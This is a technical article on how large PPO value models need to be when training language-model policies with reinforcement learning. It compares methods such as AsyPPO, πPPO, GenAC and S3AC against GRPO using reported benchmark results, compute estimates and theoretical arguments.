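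### What a value model learns last

High explained variance can also hide a value model's weakness at telling successful attempts at a problem from failed ones. When Li and colleagues tested their value model on responses cut off after 256 tokens, it predicted final success with an AUC of 0.958, almost entirely by recognizing which problems were hard. For attempts at the same problem, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance, and 99.6% of the variation in the predictions was between problems. At 4,096 tokens, the AUC for attempts at the same problem rose to 0.84.

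GRPO's group average already corrects for how hard a problem is. A value model can add information about where a particular response went right or wrong, but it seems to learn this last.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, measured this directly. At λ = 1, the difference between the advantages of neighboring tokens is the change in predicted value:

$$A_t-A_{t+1}=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

To find the true change in the chance of a correct final answer, they stopped responses at nine points and let the policy finish each one 128 times. In one response, the policy correctly found that sin² *x* = 0 and then wrongly concluded that the only solution is *x* = 0. That chance fell by 99 percentage points, but PPO's value model predicted a rise of 4 points. Over many such steps, the value model got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% at the end, so it didn't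 improve as the policy changed.

Their method, tracking-value PPO, builds the change into the value model. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is a probability, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}+\log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{P(y_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}$$

If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the chance rises to 75%. An ordinary value model predicts each value from scratch, whereas the new one outputs the last term for each token, adds up the terms so far and converts the total into a probability. It still learns only from final outcomes.

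With eight responses per prompt, this raised an 8B policy's average on mathematics tests from 37.5% under ordinary PPO to 45.9%, and a 4B policy's from 34.6% to 41.6%. GRPO scored 38.5% with the 8B policy and 35.4% with the 4B policy. The gains are surprisingly large given how little the tracking improved. With the policy held fixed, the new value model got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary one trained with the same loss.

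The improvement in the advantages was much bigger. After the first checkpoint, their signs agreed with the reference estimates 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. At λ = 1, both methods' updates are correct on average, so most of the benefit probably comes from less noise. On this evidence, Wang and colleagues' baseline is clearly better than PPO's, but it still doesn't reliably identify which step of a solution went wrong.

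## How large the value model needs to be

PPO's value model usually has as many parameters as the policy, often because both start as copies of the same pretrained model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives doubled memory use as one reason methods without a value model, such as GRPO, have become the default. But PPO doesn't require the two models to be the same size. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's 175B policy with a 6B value model.

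A smaller value model also makes each step cheaper. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, count 10 operations per policy parameter for each token in a GRPO step, including generation, and 8 more per parameter for the value model. If it is $r$ times the size of the policy, then

$$\frac{\text{compute for a PPO step}}{\text{compute for a GRPO step}}=1+0.8\,r$$

For a 4B policy, a value model of the same size adds 80% to the compute, while a 0.6B value model adds 12%. The smaller model therefore needs to improve training much less to justify the added compute.

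It is not obvious how hard the value model's task is. *HiPER* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents, argues that predicting one number is much simpler than writing a response. In its tests on simulated household tasks, a moderately smaller value model remained competitive with a full-size one. But a value model has to judge whether a partial solution is on track and predict what this particular policy will do next. A model that can't solve the problem itself may be bad at both.

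### Two small value models for a 14B policy

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested small value models on mathematics with Qwen3 policies of 4B, 8B and 14B. A single 0.6B value model improved an 8B policy, but less than a full-size one did. The table shows the results for the 14B policy. Its memory figures use the earlier rule of 16 bytes per trained parameter.

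| Value models | Memory | Result for the 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.7B | 27 GB | no reliable learning |
| Two 1.7B, AsyPPO | 54 GB | substantial gains |
| One 4B | 64 GB | effective learning |
| Two 4B, AsyPPO | 128 GB | best scores |
| One 14B, ordinary PPO | 224 GB | about 3% worse than AsyPPO |

The same 1.7B value model that failed with the 14B policy worked with an 8B policy, so the size a value model needs seems to depend on the policy. Two 1.7B models and one 4B model both work, and the pair takes almost as much memory as the 4B model, so most of the memory saving comes from not using a 14B value model.

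Adding a second value model alone helped little. Both models started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same responses, so their predictions were nearly identical. AsyPPO, the team's method, makes them differ by dividing the data. The policy writes 32 responses to each problem, and each value model trains on a different half, so both see every problem but learn from different responses. A random division could give them different problems, and their disagreements would then partly reflect which problems each had seen.

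The program averages the two predictions to compute the advantages. Using the lower prediction worked less well, although using the lowest score was a useful protection with ensembles of reward models. This is probably because a policy can exploit a reward model's overestimates, while at λ = 1, which the team used for its 8B policy, a value model's overestimates only shift the baseline.

AsyPPO also uses the disagreement between the two models, measured by the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of their predictions at each token. If they predict 0.62 and 0.60, $\sigma_t$ is 0.01, and if they predict 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.3. The policy maximizes

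$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\Big[m_t\,\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)+\eta\,h_t\,H_t\Big]$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the policy is undecided, and $\eta$ sets how strongly training encourages the policy to explore. The switch $m_t$ is 0 for the 20% of tokens with the least disagreement and 1 for the rest. Liu and colleagues argue that the policy has little left to learn at those low-disagreement tokens and that further updates would cause overfitting. The switch $h_t$ is 0 for the 20% with the most disagreement, which tend to be adverbs and interjections, where exploring doesn't help the reasoning.

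Ignoring the tokens with the least disagreement raised accuracy by about 6 points when each batch was used for four rounds of updates. Restricting the entropy term gave about 7 points more than applying it everywhere. Overall, AsyPPO beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with the 4B policy and about 3% with the 8B and 14B policies, and it beat GRPO by about 3 points with the 14B policy. It also used about 20% less peak memory than ordinary PPO and took about 20 seconds less per step.

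These gains don't show that two small value models are better than one large one, because ordinary PPO had neither switch. Unlike a baseline, the switches also change what the policy learns on average. With an 8B policy, pairs of larger value models still led to higher peak scores. The team recommends using the largest that fit in memory. The published settings list only one random seed.

### Giving the value model other attempts to read

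Another way to help a small value model is to give it more information. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called πPPO. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program checks them. When the value model evaluates one solution, it also reads two of the other seven, normally one labeled correct and one labeled incorrect. If the other seven are all correct or all incorrect, it reads any two of them with their labels. If all seven are incorrect, it also gets the right answer.

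Because the policy never reads this extra text, it works the same way during and after training. The text doesn't bias the policy's updates either. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) states that extra information adds no bias if it is independent of the next token, given the response so far. The other solutions meet this condition because the policy wrote them separately. Liang and colleagues also used λ = 1, so the value model's predictions act only as a baseline and, by the earlier proof, don't change the average update.

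The value model's input has to exclude the solution being evaluated. If the value model could read the solution's final result, it could predict the reward perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

The table compares ordinary PPO with πPPO on five sets of competition problems.

| Policy | Method | Value model | Explained variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
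| 4B | PPO | 4B | 0.446 | 43.5% |
| 4B | πPPO | 0.6B | 0.655 | 47.8% |
| 4B | πPPO | 4B | 0.692 | 50.3% |
| 8B | PPO | 8B | 0.564 | 47.9% |
| 8B | πPPO | 1.7B | 0.632 | 49.9% |
| 8B | πPPO | 8B | 0.659 | 51.6% |

The small value models with extra information predicted better than ordinary full-size ones and trained better policies. At λ = 1, their explained variance implies that the standard deviation of the advantages was 21% lower than under PPO for the 4B policy and 8% lower for the 8B policy. Both policies also outscored those trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which reached 46.2% and 49.3%. Full-size value models with the same information added another 2.5 and 1.7 points, so size still mattered.

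The improvement depended on both the labels and the contrast between right and wrong solutions. Without labels, the 4B policy scored 44.1%, and with two solutions of the same kind it scored 43.6%, about the same as ordinary PPO. It scored 45.6% when the value model was given only the right answer. The improvement therefore doesn't come just from giving the value model more text.

Two labeled attempts also give a good indication of a problem's difficulty, and knowing the difficulty can raise explained variance by itself. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the full-size value models could pick the most promising of several partial solutions to the same problem. Near the end of the solutions, πPPO's value model scored about 50% and PPO's about 15%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

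Processing the extra text reduces the compute savings. If all solutions are equally long, the value model processes three times as much text, so a 0.6B value model uses about 45% as much compute as an ordinary 4B one, and a 1.7B model about 64% as much as an ordinary 8B one. The method also requires several responses to each prompt, whereas PPO can work with one.

### Why more parameters may not help

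Shan and colleagues froze an 8B policy and trained value models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B to predict the policy's chance of solving a problem from a partial solution. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size, and trained ten copies with different random seeds. To estimate the true chances, they had the policy finish each of 14,190 partial solutions 16 times.

All five sizes had similar average errors, and at every size the errors varied a lot from seed to seed. Results from a single seed, such as AsyPPO's steady improvement with larger value models, are therefore weak evidence about size. Both findings could still be correct, because AsyPPO's value models had to learn while the policy was changing, and larger ones may learn faster even if they end up no more accurate.

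Shan and colleagues offer an explanation from complexity theory:

1. An ordinary value model produces its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. However long the partial solution is, it can do only a fixed number of steps one after another.
2. With limited numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers circuits with a fixed number of layers. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input.
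3. Earlier theoretical work constructed families of decision tasks in which computing the value of the best possible policy is as hard as any problem in P.
4. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no ordinary value model can compute those values exactly for inputs of every length. Making the model wider doesn't change this, but letting it write out its reasoning can, because each new token requires another pass through the network.

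This shows that a one-pass model cannot compute some value functions, assuming TC⁰ is smaller than P, but the value of a partial mathematics solution may not be one of them. The constructed tasks concern the best possible policy, whereas PPO's value model predicts the value of the current one. The result is also about exact answers as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't establish whether a 14B model should beat a 0.6B one on solutions of at most 8,192 tokens. The experiment is consistent with the theory, but poor training could produce the same flat results.

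Some evidence suggests that training is part of the problem. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that value models' predictions stay fairly flat over a response while the true chance of success changes sharply. PPO normally trains the value model at every token, but neighboring tokens provide nearly the same training signal. Training it at only three widely separated points in each response made its predictions less flat and improved the policy at every size tested. These value models still predicted in one pass, so the flatness wasn't entirely due to the limit on sequential steps.

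### A value model that reasons first

Shan and colleagues' alternative, GenAC, uses a language model that writes about 300 tokens of reasoning before it gives a value. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and the policy's recent success rate. The reasoning covers the problem's difficulty, the policy's apparent ability and any mistakes in the solution. The model then gives a score from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to get the value. It repeats this for each segment of about 120 tokens.

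The team first trained the model to imitate GPT-5's reasoning and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1-(R-\hat v)^2$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\hat v$ is the prediction. If the policy has a 60% chance of success, predicting 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while predicting 0.9 earns 0.67. The best strategy is therefore to report the true probability.

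With reasoning, larger value models did make smaller errors, and the results varied less between seeds. At every size, the reasoning model was more accurate than the one-pass model. On the kind of problems used in training, the typical error fell only from 26 to 23 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.067 to 0.053). On AIME problems, which were harder, the typical error fell from 23 to 16 points. The reasoning model also chose the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the one-pass model and 12.5% for chance.

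Greater general ability wasn't enough to make GPT-5 a good value model. Even with the information about the policy in its prompt, it had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B model. Unlike the 8B model, GPT-5 had not been trained to predict this policy's successes and failures.

The better predictions led to a small improvement in the policy. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GenAC scored 51.9% in one run. PPO with a pretrained value model averaged 50.9% over three runs, the best of which reached 51.2%, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. Including the pretraining of the value models, GenAC used about 2.1 times as much compute as PPO and 4.5 times as much as GRPO. The team didn't try to minimize GenAC's compute, and writing fewer evaluations per response would reduce it. The comparison used equal numbers of training steps, so it doesn't show that GenAC is the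 best use of a fixed amount of compute.

### A lower loss at 397B

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report apparently contrary evidence in *S3AC*. They pretrained two ordinary one-pass value models, both mixture-of-experts models, with 35B and 397B parameters. The larger one had a lower and steadier loss, and they suggest it has a greater capacity to fit values.

However, the two models' training data differed. The 35B model was trained on 1.13 million responses (6.24 billion tokens), and the 397B model on 1.85 million responses (10 billion tokens). Shen and colleagues also don't report using the same policies to write both sets of responses, and they compare the loss on training data rather than held-out responses.

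A value model could have a lower loss simply because its policy's outcomes are easier to predict. Rewards in this work are +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. If a policy succeeds half the time, always predicting its average reward gives a loss of 0.5. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the same strategy gives a loss of 0.18.

The 397B result doesn't contradict Shan and colleagues' finding, which was based on errors on held-out problems with a single frozen policy. A 397B value model may be better than a 35B one, but this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the data.

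### Better training at the same size

Shen and colleagues also compared two 35B value models, one pretrained only on responses from the initial policy and the other on responses from policies of varying strength. The second predicted rewards better early in the main training run, and the policy trained with it averaged 80.8 on seven benchmarks after 1,600 updates, compared with 79.9 for the policy trained with the first.

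Only 5% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% for a later version of the policy. A value model trained only on the initial responses can learn that a long answer is almost certainly wrong, which stops being true as the policy improves. The broader dataset was also five times as large, though, so some of the benefit may come from having more data.

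*EasyPPO* (2026) likewise improved PPO by changing how the value model trains. When a response exceeds the length limit, only the value model trains on it. The method also gives less weight to prompts whose rewards vary widely, so that a few of them don't dominate the update. Its best validation scores exceeded PPO's by a relative 15% on a programming benchmark, 9% on multi-step search and 2% on AIME problems.

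### Large value networks in simulated control

Outside language models, researchers have more often made the policy small and kept the value network large, because a robot only needs the policy once it is trained. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank policies for simulated robots to as little as 1% of their usual number of weights and left the value networks unchanged. They ran each setting with ten seeds, and performance fell as the policy shrank.

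The large value networks did not make up for a small policy, and they overfitted more as the policy got smaller. The main cause seems to have been poor data. A full-size policy also did worse when it trained on experience collected by a small one. The smallest policy generally improved when it trained on a full-size policy's experience.

The value networks also underestimated values. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two of them and uses the lower prediction. Using the average or the higher prediction instead recovered much of the lost performance, and on one task it made small policies better than a full-size policy trained the usual way. This supports the idea that data and how the predictions are combined can matter more than the size of the value network. But soft actor-critic trains the policy to maximize the value network's output directly, so value errors can change the policy's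 goal, which they can't do in PPO at λ = 1. The policy also starts with no pretraining. These results therefore don't indicate how many parameters a language model's value model needs.

### Compared with no value model

A value model is worth using only if it leads to a better policy than GRPO can produce with the same resources. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that which method is better depends on the batch size.

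They describe each method by how well its average update aligns with the ideal direction, $c$, and how noisy its updates are, $\nu$. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected alignment is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose that a value model reduces the noise from 1,000 to 100, but its errors lower $c$ from 1 to 0.8.

| Responses per batch | Alignment with a value model | Alignment without one |
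|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Larger batches average out noise but can't remove the bias a value model causes. The value model therefore helps most with small batches and becomes a disadvantage with very large ones. If it caused no bias, its advantage would shrink as batches grew but wouldn't disappear.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On short mathematics problems, GRPO caught up with PPO at 256 responses per batch when PPO relied only lightly on the value model's later predictions. When PPO relied on them heavily, GRPO was ahead from 1,024 responses onward. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO was still ahead at 512 responses, and the two were level at 2,048, though each setting had only one training run. The value models in these experiments had information that the policy did not, such as a reference solution on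 the mathematics problems, so PPO might lose its lead sooner with an ordinary value model. Wei and colleagues conclude that value models are most worthwhile when the compute budget is small.

Part of what a value model provides doesn't require a second language model. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, trained a linear probe on the policy's internal activations to predict the policy's average success on each prompt. The probe was often more accurate than a separate value model the size of the policy, but only the probe had the advantage of also using activations from a complete response. To keep the baseline valid, the method samples two responses to each prompt and uses the probe's prediction from one as the baseline for the other.

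Needing only two responses per prompt leaves room for more prompts in a batch. Choi and colleagues show that if a batch contains $B$ responses, with $m$ for each prompt, the variance of the update is

$$\frac{\Sigma_w}{B}+\frac{m\,\Sigma_b}{B}$$

where $\Sigma_w$ comes from differences between responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ from differences between prompts. With eight responses per prompt, the second term is four times as large as with two. Their method outperformed DAPO with the same compute budget. But it gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't replace a value model that judges partial responses.

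S3AC's results suggest that a value model is particularly useful when there is only one response per prompt. In that setting, Shen and colleagues' 35B policy averaged 80.9 with S3AC, compared with 70.4 for the best method without a value model, which used the batch's average reward as its baseline. Some of this gap comes from how S3AC chooses prompts. With ordinary prompt selection and half the batch size, S3AC scored 74.4. With eight responses per prompt, S3AC scored 80.5 and an improved version of GRPO scored 76.4, but S3AC took 27% to 40% longer per update.

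### When a larger value model is worth it

Making the value model as large as the policy is safe but often unnecessary. The single small value models that worked well here had between 15% and 29% of the policy's parameters, from 0.6B for a 4B policy to 4B for a 14B policy. A 1.7B value model, about 12% of the policy's size, failed with a 14B policy. All of these policies had 14B parameters or fewer and most were trained on mathematics, so the range may not apply to much larger policies or to training on human preferences.

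A larger value model is most likely to help when a small one can't follow the policy's reasoning, or when the value model writes out its own reasoning. The value model's accuracy also matters more when λ is below 1. If the developer only needs a baseline for each prompt, a probe or a group average may be enough.

If a small value model predicts poorly, better pretraining data and labeled attempts are worth trying before adding parameters. A developer can then freeze the policy and train value models of several sizes on the same responses, with a few random seeds for each size. The most useful test is how well each model distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. If the larger models don't do this better, the extra memory is better used elsewhere.
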